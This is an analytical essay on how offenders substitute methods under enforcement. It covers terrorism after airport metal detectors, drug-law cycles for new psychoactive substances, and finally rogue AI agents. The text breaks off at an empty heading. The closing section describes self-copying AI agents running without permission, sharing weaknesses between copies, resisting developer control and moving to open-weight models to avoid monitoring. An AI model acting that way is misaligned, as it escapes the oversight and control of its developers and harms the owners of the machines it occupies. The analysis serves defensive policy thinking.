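*K*ₜ = *a* + *bK*ₜ₋₁ + *cH*ₜ₋₁ + *dM*ₜ + error

Here *M* is 0 before metal detectors and 1 afterwards, and *d* is their immediate effect on kidnappings. Some of that effect carries over into later quarters. If *d* is 2, *b* is 0.5 and hijackings have no influence, kidnappings are 2 above their earlier level in the first quarter and 3 above it in the second, and the increase approaches 4 in the long run.

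Enders and Sandler found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats. But there were more assassinations, kidnappings and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside.

In *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a University of Alabama article about Enders's work, Bocchino reports that Enders later described the effect of metal detectors as one-for-one substitution, meaning that they reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents. Yet Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) had rated metal detectors the most successful of the four policies they examined. Both assessments can be right only if success means fewer hijackings, regardless of what happens to other attacks.

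The equations also can't separate the effect of metal detectors from the effects of other lasting changes that began in early 1973. If kidnapping was becoming more common worldwide for political reasons, *d* would include that increase.

### Fortified embassies

Embassies provide a second test, with a different period and target. Enders and Sandler found that stronger embassy defences reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. The victims were officials and military personnel outside protected compounds, according to the US National Science Foundation article *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*. Attackers had changed their method and location but still pursued the same kind of victim.

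Attacks on diplomats outside fortified buildings are more convincing evidence of substitution than the rise in kidnappings after 1973, because a diplomat who leaves such a building is an obvious alternative target. But the long-run estimates are less certain than they look. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) note in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* that many long-run estimates in this literature lack the information needed to calculate a margin of error.

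### Why the average is not a net effect

Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 works on terrorism and found only seven evaluations of counter-terrorism measures that were at least moderately rigorous. In their combined estimates for airport security, hijackings fell by 6.25 per period, usually a quarter (95% confidence interval 3.14 to 8.79), and other attacks rose by 6.75 (3.68 to 9.82). The average across all the estimates was a fall of 0.96, which was not statistically significant.

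The combined figures can't show the net effect of metal detectors, because 6.75 is the average rise across several kinds of outcome. If kidnappings, assassinations and bombings each rose by seven, the average rise would be seven but there would be 21 more attacks. The categories also overlap, since a kidnapping in which someone dies can count both as a kidnapping and as an attack with deaths. Lum and colleagues write that the effects cancel out, but they also warn that the combined figures are only illustrative.

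The estimates also share most of their evidence. Thirteen of the 16 airport-security results that Lum and colleagues plot come from papers by Enders, Sandler and their co-authors. Every study except Landes's relied mainly on versions of the same chronology of international terrorism. Agreement between the studies shows that the result holds under different methods, but it is little evidence that other data would produce the same result.

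The combined estimate for embassies was a fall of 0.45, with an interval from a fall of 2.17 to a rise of 1.27. Lum and colleagues concluded that fortification did not appear to reduce attacks on embassies and diplomats. But they averaged outcomes that included hijackings, threats and bombings, so a rise in assassinations could offset a fall in embassy sieges. The estimate is therefore consistent with Enders and Sandler's finding that sieges fell.

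CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, calls airport screening "promising" based on the fall in hijackings. It adds that the studies are too old to be much use in judging airport security today.

### Most hijackers were not terrorists

Dugan and colleagues analysed 826 hijacking attempts from around the world between 1947 and 1985. About a third of the hijackers wanted to go to Cuba, and others wanted ransom money or political asylum. Only 123 attempts, or 15%, had a terrorist motive.

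The researchers measured the days until the next attempt and estimated how each policy changed the rate of new attempts. In their model, a policy with coefficient *β* multiplies that rate by e^*β*. The coefficient for the measures of early 1973 was −0.949, so the rate fell to 39% of its previous level. The table converts their coefficients to percentages and adds confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

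| Hijackings | Attempts | Change in rate after early 1973 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 826 | −61% | −72% to −46% |
| From American airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| With no terrorist motive | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| With a terrorist motive | 123 | −47% | −77% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues' results don't justify their conclusion that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. The best estimate is that terrorist attempts fell by almost half, a result that narrowly missed the 5% significance level in their one-sided test. The sample was too small for a precise answer. They do acknowledge that their results only weakly support a difference between terrorists and other hijackers.

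Metal detectors may not have caused all of the fall in hijackings either. Within a month of their introduction, the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers, and the American aviation authority required police at passenger checkpoints, so Dugan and colleagues had to treat the three measures as one. The rate of hijackings to Cuba had already fallen by about a third after Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, before the detectors were introduced.

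The authority also counted a hijacking attempt only if the hijacker got past the security gate, so a man arrested at the metal detector would not appear in the data. Part of the fall in recorded attempts could therefore reflect arrests at the gate rather than people giving up the idea, and people in custody were not free to switch to kidnapping.

Hijackers had different motives, so the combined estimates may overstate how much terrorists switched to other attacks. Someone who hijacks a plane to get to Havana gains nothing by kidnapping an ambassador, and probably stops when hijacking becomes harder, as situational crime prevention suggests. If such people accounted for many of the hijackings that disappeared, terrorists gave up fewer hijackings than the total suggests, and substitution probably doesn't explain all of an equally large rise in other attacks.

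### Following the groups that had attacked aircraft

To test whether terrorists substitute one method for another, researchers need to know what the blocked groups did next. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to this by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They examined whether these groups changed their methods, targets and weapons, and found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion of benefits. Metal detectors seem to have pushed the groups towards some alternatives and reduced their use of others.

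Hsu and Apel's design excludes hijackers who only wanted to get to Cuba and groups that never had any interest in planes. But it has only three years of data from before the 1973 change, because the Global Terrorism Database starts in 1970. Also, a group that had already attacked aircraft by 1973 may have been near its peak, and if it then declined for unrelated reasons, the fall in all its attacks could look like a diffusion of benefits.

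Their database has a clear advantage over the one Enders and Sandler used because it includes domestic attacks as well as those that involve more than one country. Domestic attacks were more than three times as common as transnational ones between 1970 and 2001 (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*). If a group gave up hijacking foreign airliners and began shooting police officers at home, it would appear in Enders and Sandler's data to have stopped its attacks.

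### Taking away the budget

If groups switch because their resources are fixed, a government can try to reduce those resources instead of guarding one target after another. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which raise the resources an attack requires or lower its chance of success, from proactive ones, which go after the group itself. Enders favours cutting off weapons, funds and recruits because this hinders every kind of attack. In the example with 200 units, a 25% budget cut reduces both hijackings and kidnappings by 25%, however readily groups switch.

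Terrorist groups can look for new resources as well as new methods. After September 2001, governments targeted the charities and other channels that financed terrorism. Gaibulloev and Sandler link this pressure to a rise in the share of international terrorist attacks that were kidnappings for ransom.

Force can also provoke more attacks. In Lum and colleagues' review, the 1986 American raid on Libya was followed in the short run by about 15 more incidents per period (interval 3 to 27). Many of these were threats or attacks without casualties, and there was no clear long-term effect. Some groups may have brought forward attacks they had already planned, which would be displacement in time.

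### Trains, vehicles and knives

Hijacking is now rare. *In 2023, Airline Hijackings Are More Fiction Than Fact* (Recommend, 2023), a travel trade magazine article, cites Aviation Safety Network figures of 86 hijackings in 1969, at least ten in every year from 1971 to 2002, and five or fewer a year since 2009. Hijacking therefore became this rare long after metal detectors first reduced it. *The Terrorist Threat to Transportation Targets and Preventive Measures* (Jenkins, 2023) reports that attacks on public surface transport, such as trains and buses, rose steadily into the 2010s.

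This looks like displacement from planes to trains, but much of the rise came decades after 1973 and involved different groups in different countries. Easier targets may have attracted groups that could never have hijacked a plane.

The same doubt applies to attacks with vehicles and knives. In July 2016 a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and in January 2025 another driver killed 14 in New Orleans. Such attacks need little money and no organisation. One explanation is that security services have made bombings and hijackings so difficult that extremists settle for simpler methods. Another is that these attackers are different people from those who would plan a bombing or hijacking. Gaibulloev and Sandler describe a "leaderless jihad", in which people radicalise at home without joining a group. Such a person has no budget to shift from one method to another, and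 may never have been able to carry out a more complicated attack.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need evidence that an organisation abandoned a complex plan because of security and then chose a simple attack, or that simple attacks increased first where other methods became harder. A rising share of simple attacks is not enough. Armed attacks made up 12% of international terrorist incidents in 1968–2001 and 25% in 2002–16, but their number hardly changed, from 43 to 42 a year. Their share rose because bombings became much less common.

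If security pushes attackers towards everyday objects, further displacement may be hard to prevent, because governments cannot restrict cars and kitchen knives the way airports restrict weapons. The shift could still reduce deaths, since most knife attacks kill fewer people than a large bomb.

### Did the substitutes kill more people?

According to NSF, Todd Sandler argued that when terrorists turned from well-protected buildings to people, there may have been fewer incidents but more casualties. Gaibulloev and Sandler's figures show fewer international attacks after 2001 but many more casualties per attack, and total casualties rose. The casualty rates in the table are calculated from their totals and include both deaths and injuries.

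| Method | Attacks a year, 1968–2001 | Attacks a year, 2002–16 | Casualties per attack, 1968–2001 | Casualties per attack, 2002–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 162 | 57 | 3.8 | 21.6 |
| Hostage-taking | 52 | 39 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Armed attack | 43 | 42 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Assassination | 31 | 13 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| All, including others | 358 | 165 | 2.7 | 11.1 |

Nearly all of the increase came from each method becoming deadlier, and switching between these methods explains very little of it. If each method had stayed as deadly as it was before 2002 and only the mix had changed, casualties per attack would have risen from 2.7 to 2.9, about 3% of the actual rise. Gaibulloev and Sandler attribute much of the increase to religious extremist groups, some of which use suicide bombings and try to kill as many people as possible, while left-wing groups had generally tried to limit casualties. Switching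 within a category, for example from small bombs to large ones, could also have contributed, but the table would not show it.

The averages also don't show that assassinations hurt more people than the embassy sieges they may have replaced. Before 2002, assassinations caused 1.8 casualties on average and hostage-takings caused 2.0. But these figures combine deaths and injuries, and more of the assassins' victims probably died, because assassins intend to kill.

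Hijacking may have been much deadlier than the table implies. The four hijackings of 11 September 2001 caused about 9,000 casualties, including almost 3,000 deaths and more than twice as many injuries. The hostage-taking category includes hijackings but records only 3,581 casualties from 1968 to 2001, so it must leave out most of those. Adding all 9,000 would raise the share of the increase explained by changes of method to only about 9%. It would also give hostage-taking the most casualties per attack of any category before 2002, at about 7.

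Even if terrorists replaced each blocked hijacking with a hostage-taking, blocking hijackings could still be worthwhile if it prevented the rare one that kills thousands. At two casualties each, about 4,500 ordinary hostage-takings would harm as many people as the hijackers did on September 11, 2001.

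## Can drug laws keep up with new substances?

New psychoactive substances are drugs that the international drug conventions don't yet control, and many imitate controlled drugs. They make substitution unusually easy, because a maker whose product becomes illegal can switch to a closely related one that is still legal.

In a Chinese court case, a middleman had asked a chemist named Liu to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. After Liu learned that the drug he had produced was already banned in China, he made four related compounds, three of which went to buyers abroad. He told the court that he thought a new compound would get around the law, the South China Morning Post reported.

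The cycle then repeats. A laboratory identifies the new drug in a police seizure or a dead user's blood, officials collect evidence of harm, the government bans the drug, and makers switch to another chemically related one.

### How long a ban takes

The European Union's latest completed bans, on three synthetic cathinones, show which stages of the process take up the time. Synthetic cathinones are stimulants related to the active ingredient in the khat plant. The dates come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025), the Council of the EU, and *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026), a notice from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA).

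| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| EUDA issues initial reports | 4 April 2025 | – |
| Commission requests risk assessments | 15 April 2025 | 11 |
| EUDA delivers them | 27 May 2025 | 42 |
| Commission adopts the ban | 14 October 2025 | 140 |
| Publication, after Parliament and Council review | 23 December 2025 | 70 |
| Ban enters into force | 12 January 2026 | 20 |
| Deadline for national laws | 12 July 2026 | 181 |

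The whole process took 464 days, or about 15 months, and the scientific assessment accounted for only six weeks of it.

A much longer delay came before the process began. The agency had formally notified one of the three drugs, 2-MMC, in May 2014, according to EUDA (2025). But 2-MMC was uncommon for years, and 1,902 of the 2,196 cases that authorities reported between 2013 and 2024 came in 2022 or later. It is therefore fairer to count the delay from that surge, about three and a half years before the EU ban took effect. By the time the Commission acted, 21 of the 27 member states had already controlled the drug under their own laws.

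Cychlorphine, an opioid stronger than fentanyl, is a more worrying case. Swedish police seized less than a gram of it in August 2024. EUDA issued a notification about it six months later and published an initial report, *Cychlorphine* (2026), in June 2026. If the remaining steps take as long as they did for the cathinones, national bans will be due around September 2027. The EU may move faster, since Euronews (2026) reported that it had fast-tracked the drug for risk assessment. Eleven member states had already banned cychlorphine by May 2026.

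### Six kinds of law

Governments have tried several ways to shorten the cycle.

| Method | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | Specific drugs | Every new relative needs a new ban |
| Temporary ban | Specific drugs, before full evidence is available | Lapses unless the government acts again |
| Generic ban | A chemical family, including drugs nobody has made yet | Makers can move just outside the definition |
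| Similarity test | Anything close enough to a banned drug | Courts have to decide what is close enough |
| Blanket ban | Anything psychoactive that the law doesn't exempt | Police still have to find it |
| Licensing | Everything except products shown to be low-risk | Makers may be unable to prove low risk |

Listing banned drugs by name makes clear what is illegal, but the list grows slowly. *Playing Whack-a-Mole*, published by TalkingDrugs, an advocacy site critical of drug prohibition, reports that China banned 25 fentanyl-related drugs by name between 2015 and 2019, before it banned the whole class.

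Temporary bans save time by postponing the full assessment. The US Drug Enforcement Administration can ban a substance with 30 days' notice if it finds an imminent hazard to public safety. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third. British ministers can impose a temporary ban for up to a year.

A generic ban defines a family of drugs by a shared chemical structure and a set of variations on it. This definition is hard to write. Britain introduced a generic ban on nitazenes, a family of strong synthetic opioids, in January 2025. By October, its official advisers had learned of two new nitazenes that would have fallen outside a definition they had proposed eleven months earlier (ACMD, 2025). They recommended widening it, but only after consulting universities and drug companies, because too broad a definition can make legitimate research chemicals illegal.

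Under the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, US prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to that drug in structure and in its actual or claimed effects. Officials don't have to list the substance first, but chemists testifying as experts often disagree about what counts as similar, and a conviction in one case doesn't settle the substance's status in the next. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also prove the defendant knew that the law controlled the substance, or knew the features that made it an analogue.

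Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 bans the production, supply and import of any psychoactive substance for human consumption, whether or not it resembles a drug that is already banned. Products such as alcohol, tobacco, caffeine and medicines are exempt. Possession remains legal outside prison unless the person intends to supply others. A Home Office review in 2018 found that the act had largely ended open sales in shops, and that use had fallen among adults in general. But street dealers had taken over some of the trade, and use remained a problem among homeless people and prisoners.

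A blanket ban covers a new drug before anyone makes it, so there is no legal delay. Yet nitazenes still reached Britain, and Reuters reported that they were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. The ban may have prevented other deaths, but faster legislation was not enough. The agency's response time, in the formula for how long a smuggling route stays open, includes the time it takes to find the drug and stop the supplier as well as to change the law.

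### New Zealand's attempt at licensing

New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2013 banned new substances by default but allowed a product to be licensed if its maker could show through testing that it posed no more than a low risk of harm. This would have given makers a reason to develop drugs that were both legal and safer.

While officials designed the full system, they gave interim approval to a few dozen existing products, mostly synthetic cannabinoids, which stayed on sale in far fewer shops than before. Residents complained about the shops and about customers' health, and animal welfare groups campaigned against testing recreational drugs on animals. In May 2014 Parliament withdrew all the interim approvals and banned makers from using animal tests to show that a product was low-risk. Regulators expected toxicity data that makers could hardly produce without such tests, and a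 decade later nobody had received a licence.

The full licensing system never operated, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether licensing works. Synthetic cannabinoids remained available illegally, and coroners provisionally linked them to at least 40 deaths in the year from June 2017. The licensed products might have prevented some of those deaths, but they had also harmed some users, and officials had never tested them to the standard the act required.

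### Synthetic cannabinoids before and after 2021

Synthetic cannabinoids act on the same brain receptors as cannabis but can be much more toxic. Chinese companies were major suppliers. In May 2021, China announced a ban on the entire class, effective 1 July. Officials said at the time that 297 variants were known worldwide and 103 had been found in China (Zhang, 2021, *Nation to become first to control entire class of synthetic cannabis*).

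Supplies to Europe then shrank, and two compounds that had dominated the market became much scarcer, according to EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). Producers responded partly by changing the product. An American forensic laboratory's *2022 Q1 Synthetic Cannabinoids Trend Report* (2022) describes new variants moving away from the chemical groups the ban covered. European countries reported 24 new cannabinoids in 2022, more than half of all new substances that year, and EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2023) suggests producers may have been trying to get around the ban.

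Production also seems to have moved closer to users. Greek police seized a laboratory in 2023, and European authorities intercepted 148 kilos of a chemical used to make several of these drugs. In 2024 Dutch authorities seized more than 107 kilos of powdered MDMB-4en-PINACA, one of the two compounds that had become scarce.

The return of an old compound shows how a class ban removes a reason to develop new variants. When a law bans only named substances, a new variant is valuable because it is legal. Once the whole chemical family is illegal, a maker willing to break the law might as well produce a variant that customers already know. A class ban can therefore reduce the number of new drugs without reducing the amount people take.

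China's ban probably reduced European supply for a year or two. Nobody measured how much people smoked before and after, so the lasting effect is unknown.

Semi-synthetic cannabinoids, which producers make by chemically altering compounds from the cannabis plant, first appeared in Europe in 2022 and were sold as legal alternatives to cannabis. They initially came mostly from the United States, so they are weak evidence of displacement from China. But they have followed the same legal cycle. The first, HHC, came under international control in December 2025, more than three years after it reached Europe, and by then shops were selling replacements.

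### From fentanyl relatives to nitazenes and orphines

The United States temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018 and made the ban permanent in July 2025. China's class ban took effect in May 2019. In Europe, nitazenes have since largely replaced fentanyl-related substances, and a newer family called orphines has begun to replace nitazenes.

The bans did much less to stop fentanyl itself. Mexican trafficking groups made it from imported chemicals, many of them from China. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 36,000 in 2019 to about 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. Older drugs persisted in Europe too. Carfentanil, a fentanyl relative, appeared in a quarter of the new-opioid seizures in 2024, and Bulgaria linked more than 100 deaths to fentanyl in 2024 and 2025.

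Nitazenes spread quickly as fake medicines. European authorities detected 380 tablets containing them in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. China banned seven nitazenes by name between 2013 and 2024, according to TalkingDrugs' *Will China's Nitazenes Ban Work?*, and the whole family on 1 July 2025.

Orphines then became more common. EUDA's figures for cychlorphine, the most widespread of them, show the change.

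| Europe | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures of cychlorphine | 18 | 142 | 68 |
| Deaths with confirmed exposure | 1 | 16 | 14 |
| Share of used syringes in Latvia containing it | 6% | 56% | – |

Cychlorphine caused or contributed to at least 17 of the 31 deaths, and was the only drug present in four. So far this is mainly a Baltic problem. Estonia had 24 of the deaths, and Estonia and Latvia together made 215 of the 228 seizures.

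EUDA, the EU's drugs agency, thinks that China's ban reduced the supply of nitazenes and that orphines are replacing them. NDEWS, a US drug monitoring system, similarly noted fewer nitazenes in late 2025 as orphines began to appear in forensic tests. UNODC (2026), the UN's drugs and crime office, also reported more orphines after the ban.

Better detection could explain some of the rise, since many laboratories don't routinely test for cychlorphine and EUDA asked countries to watch for it from March 2025. It is less likely to explain the rise in the Latvian syringes, because researchers found the drug in them in both years and the increase was ninefold.

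However, cychlorphine was probably in Europe by June 2024, a year before the ban, which would mean the ban didn't create it. European seizures of nitazene powder had already fallen from 10 kilos in 2023 to 7 in 2024, when authorities also seized more than 5 kilos of orphine powder. Suppliers may have been anticipating tighter controls or just trying new products. China's ban probably sped up a change that had already begun, as the campaign against drug flights did with coca in Peru.

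None of these figures shows whether the ban saved lives. That depends on whether nitazene deaths fell by more than orphine deaths rose, and the full death statistics for 2025 and 2026 aren't available yet.

Estonia's experience suggests that enforcement can greatly reduce drug deaths, even if only for a few years. After police broke up the main fentanyl supply in 2017, the country's drug deaths fell from about 110 that year to fewer than 30 in 2019. They passed 100 again in 2023, after nitazenes arrived. Hundreds of people may have lived longer because the drug trade took several years to adapt.

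### What the yearly count shows

The EUDA, known as the EMCDDA until 2024, counts the substances that countries report to its early warning system for the first time. The table shows its annual figures alongside some of the broader controls.

| Year | New substances | Controls introduced |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 101 | – |
| 2015 | 98 | China lists 116 substances by name |
| 2016 | 66 | UK blanket ban |
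| 2017 | 51 | – |
| 2018 | 55 | US temporary class ban on fentanyl relatives |
| 2019 | 53 | China's class ban on fentanyl relatives |
| 2020 | 46 | – |
| 2021 | 52 | China's class ban on synthetic cannabinoids |
| 2022 | 41 | – |
| 2023 | 26 | – |
| 2024 | 47 | – |
| 2025 | 50 | China's class ban on nitazenes; Dutch generic ban on cathinones |

EUDA believes that controls in Europe and in source countries have contributed to the fall since the peak, especially for fentanyl relatives and synthetic cannabinoids. The timing partly supports this, since the count almost halved between 2015 and 2017, just after China's long list and around the time of the British ban. The later class bans had no obvious effect on the count, which averaged 57 a year in 2016–2018, 46 in 2020–2022 and 41 in 2023–2025.

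The low figure for 2023 was also misleading. The agency's 2024 report, which Drug Policy Facts quotes, said the arrival of new substances appeared to be slowing. The count then nearly doubled, to a level that EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025) describes as close to usual for 2016–2022.

Comparing chemical families is a better test, because a class ban should reduce the number of new drugs mainly in the family it covers. This fits the fentanyl family, where new analogues have largely given way to other opioids. But most of the long-term decline in new synthetic cannabinoids came before China's class ban. Europe reported 30 in 2014 and about ten a year by the time of the ban. In 2025 it reported 27 new cannabinoids, but 16 were semi-synthetic, leaving 11, about the same as before the ban.

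The rival explanation is that the market has matured. Sellers no longer need a constant supply of new substances because they have found products that customers like, and because many customers now buy from ordinary drug dealers, who care less about whether a product is legal. EMCDDA's *New analysis reveals highly dynamic and resilient market for new psychoactive substances* (2024) describes a market that is still changing rapidly even though fewer new substances are appearing.

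Seizures support this reading. European authorities reported 55.1 tonnes of new psychoactive substances in 2024, up from 41.4 tonnes in 2023. These totals include recorded imports, so they don't measure police success alone. Five substances made up almost 90% of the weight, and four of them were cathinones. Reported quantities of cathinones rose from 4.5 tonnes in 2021 to 48.5 tonnes in 2024, mostly through a few bulk shipments from India. However, countries reported only a handful of new cathinones in 2025.

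Some of the main products are also old, including the cathinones 2-MMC and NEP, which have been in Europe since at least 2013. EUDA's *NEP* explains that several cathinones once supplied by Chinese companies returned in much larger quantities from a new source after China controlled them. This displacement was geographic and required no new drug. The harm was still serious, and countries have reported 63 deaths with confirmed exposure to NEP.

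Both explanations can be true. Broad bans remove the legal advantage of a new variant, which encourages sellers to settle on a few proven products. But the yearly count of new substances doesn't measure safety, because one new opioid can kill more people than 20 new cannabinoids that hardly anyone buys.

The Dutch ban on cathinones, which took effect in July 2025, should be a clearer test because most of the bulk shipments entered the EU through the Netherlands. The ban will have reduced the trade if tonnage falls across the EU without a matching rise in other stimulants, but will mostly have moved it if the shipments arrive through another country.

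### The iron law of prohibition

Critics of drug enforcement argue that it has also contributed to the rise of very strong opioids. The American campaigner Richard Cowan argued in 1986 that the harder the police press, the more potent drugs become, and called this the "iron law of prohibition". The reasoning is that a smuggler can hide more doses of a stronger drug in the same package.

Suppose that a dose costs *c* to make and weighs *w* grams, and that enforcement adds *r* to the cost of moving each gram. The delivered dose costs

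*c* + *rw*

In a hypothetical example, a dose of a weak drug costs $0.10 to make and weighs 0.1 grams, while a dose of a strong one costs $0.50 and weighs 0.01 grams.

| Enforcement cost per kilo | Weak drug, per dose | Strong drug, per dose |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| $1,000 | $0.20 | $0.51 |
| $4,444 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
| $20,000 | $2.10 | $0.70 |

Without enforcement, the weak drug costs a fifth as much as the strong one. Once enforcement adds more than about $4,400 a kilo, the strong drug is cheaper, and the price gap widens as enforcement increases.

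The argument depends on penalties rising with weight. If courts punished smugglers by the number of doses, a stronger drug would lose most of its advantage. American law adjusts only slightly for strength. A ten-year minimum sentence applies from 1 kilo of a heroin mixture or 400 grams of a fentanyl mixture. The heroin threshold is therefore two and a half times the fentanyl threshold, although fentanyl is commonly estimated to be about 50 times as strong as heroin.

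American Prohibition fits the theory well. Drinkers switched from beer to spirits, which were easier to hide, and went back to beer after repeal. But economists estimate that total alcohol consumption fell sharply at first and in the late 1920s was still perhaps a third below its level before Prohibition. Enforcement can therefore make a drug stronger while reducing how much of it people use.

The recent opioids are weaker evidence than they seem that enforcement pushes the market toward stronger drugs. Fentanyl can be cheaper per dose than heroin even before smuggling costs, because it needs no poppy fields and a dose is so small. Traffickers would therefore have reason to switch to it even under light enforcement. Successive bans also haven't always led to stronger drugs. Carfentanil is stronger than many nitazenes and was on sale before they spread. Makers seem to have looked for legal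 opioids strong enough to ship in small packages, rather than for a stronger drug each time.

Cathinones also fit the theory only in part. While importers could bring 2-MMC into the Netherlands legally, they had no reason to save space and shipped it by the tonne, as the theory predicts when there is no enforcement. But when authorities banned similar cathinones, sellers switched to another bulky one that was still legal, so a ban favours potency only if no legal substitute is available. Forces other than enforcement can also raise potency, since licensed American shops sell cannabis extracts far stronger than anything common before legalisation.

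Dealers can dilute a stronger drug, so smuggling one doesn't always lead to stronger doses. The retail purity of heroin in Europe has fallen markedly over the last four years, while seizures dropped from 9.5 tonnes in 2021 to 3.6 tonnes in 2024. Dilution is much more dangerous with fentanyl or a nitazene, because a dealer who mixes a tiny amount unevenly can put several doses into one tablet.

The Taliban's ban on opium growing may provide a stronger test of the iron law. They imposed it in April 2022, and the area under cultivation in Afghanistan fell by 95% the next year. Heroin has remained available in Europe, partly because Afghan stockpiles still held around 12,000 tonnes of opium in 2025, according to one estimate cited by EUDA. If those stocks run down and other growers can't replace them, the iron law predicts that traffickers will turn to the strongest synthetic opioids. If users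 mostly move to treatment, or to bulkier drugs such as cathinones, the iron law will have failed in the market where its supporters have most reason to expect it to hold.

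## Would suppressing rogue AI follow the same pattern?

Suppressing rogue AI could become a contest like suppressing smuggling, but with both sides moving much faster. A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the authority of its developer and operator. In the scenario that most worries security researchers, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) run on other people's machines without permission and copy themselves to more machines. Defenders, who have to obey the law, try to remove them.

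*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models have copied themselves in tests, and in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. But to persist, rogue agents would have to obtain computing power and money, keep the same aims through many rounds of copying, and resist their developer's attempts to regain control. No publicly known system has done all of this, so the arguments on both sides rest on analogies, simple models and exercises.

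The scenario is also narrower than what governments are preparing for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. That could happen with a single system that never copies itself, so defenders would have no copies to track down.

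### Why pressure might achieve less

A drug network that loses its chemist may need months to find another it trusts. Even cartels, which recruit thousands of people a year, have to find and train them. An AI agent needs only another suitable machine to replace a lost copy, and the new copy starts with all the skills of the old one.

Copies of a rogue AI could also share what they learn more easily than trafficking cells do. If one copy found a weakness in a common program, it could tell every other copy within minutes. But defenders could look for messages between copies, so the trade-off between control and security that Jacob Shapiro describes in covert groups may apply to software too.

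Deterrence is a bigger problem for defenders. Diffusion of benefits often depends on offenders' fear of being caught, but software can't be imprisoned, and deleting one copy doesn't frighten the others. An agent might still avoid a well-defended target because an attack would use too many resources, but it could then attack a weaker one. People who deliberately release self-copying agents can still fear prison, so this argument applies fully only to agents acting on their own.

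The law also slows defenders down. They usually can't legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a copy, and deleting copies in ten countries may require help from ten governments. A weak or corrupt government might shelter the agents for money, as militias in Myanmar shelter scam centres.

Criminal systems spread over many machines are hard to remove. Some large botnets (networks of hijacked computers) have survived for years despite aggressive enforcement. After police closed Silk Road, a dark-web drug market, replacements appeared within months. But people rebuilt these systems, so they are only indirect evidence about software that has to rebuild itself.

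### The shift to open-weight models

Closing down one AI model may move rogue activity to another. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch how people use it, ban users or withdraw it. The developer can therefore stop all the rogue agents that depend on the model at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run a private copy that nobody can recall.

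People who use AI for hacking can switch models fairly easily, much as drug makers switch to a related compound. Switching is harder for an AI agent acting on its own, because its abilities come from the model it runs on. If it loses access to that model, someone or something else has to set up a replacement.

The quality of the replacement therefore matters a great deal. The best public measurements are in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on simulated networks that the models had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven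 months earlier. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

Because AI is improving quickly, a lag of four to seven months can mean a large difference in ability. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks only 30–50% as long. This comparison is rough because the lag and the doubling time come from different tests.

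The gap between open-weight and closed models may also have grown since the release of the models that GLM-5.2 matched. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't assume that open-weight models will make similar jumps. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open-weight release in July, and found in preliminary results that it was significantly weaker than the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

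Restricting closed models only delays access to a given level of ability, but the delay can still help defenders. If hackers have to use a model that is several months behind, some attacks will fail that would otherwise have succeeded, and defenders gain time to fix the flaws that the newest models can find. The benefit depends on what defenders do with those months. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it argues that there is little point in debating access to Anthropic's Mythos models because open-weight models are catching up.

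A weaker model can also compensate by being cheap. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the cost of one run with a closed model. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, each success would cost about $60, less than a single closed-model run. But each of the 49 failures would give real defenders a chance to notice the attack. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its tests can't measure how much that matters.

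Switching models can also make the problem harder to detect. A closed model's developer can spot suspicious use and report it, but nobody can monitor an open-weight model on a private computer. This would be malign displacement if most of the activity continued undetected.

### Why pressure might achieve more

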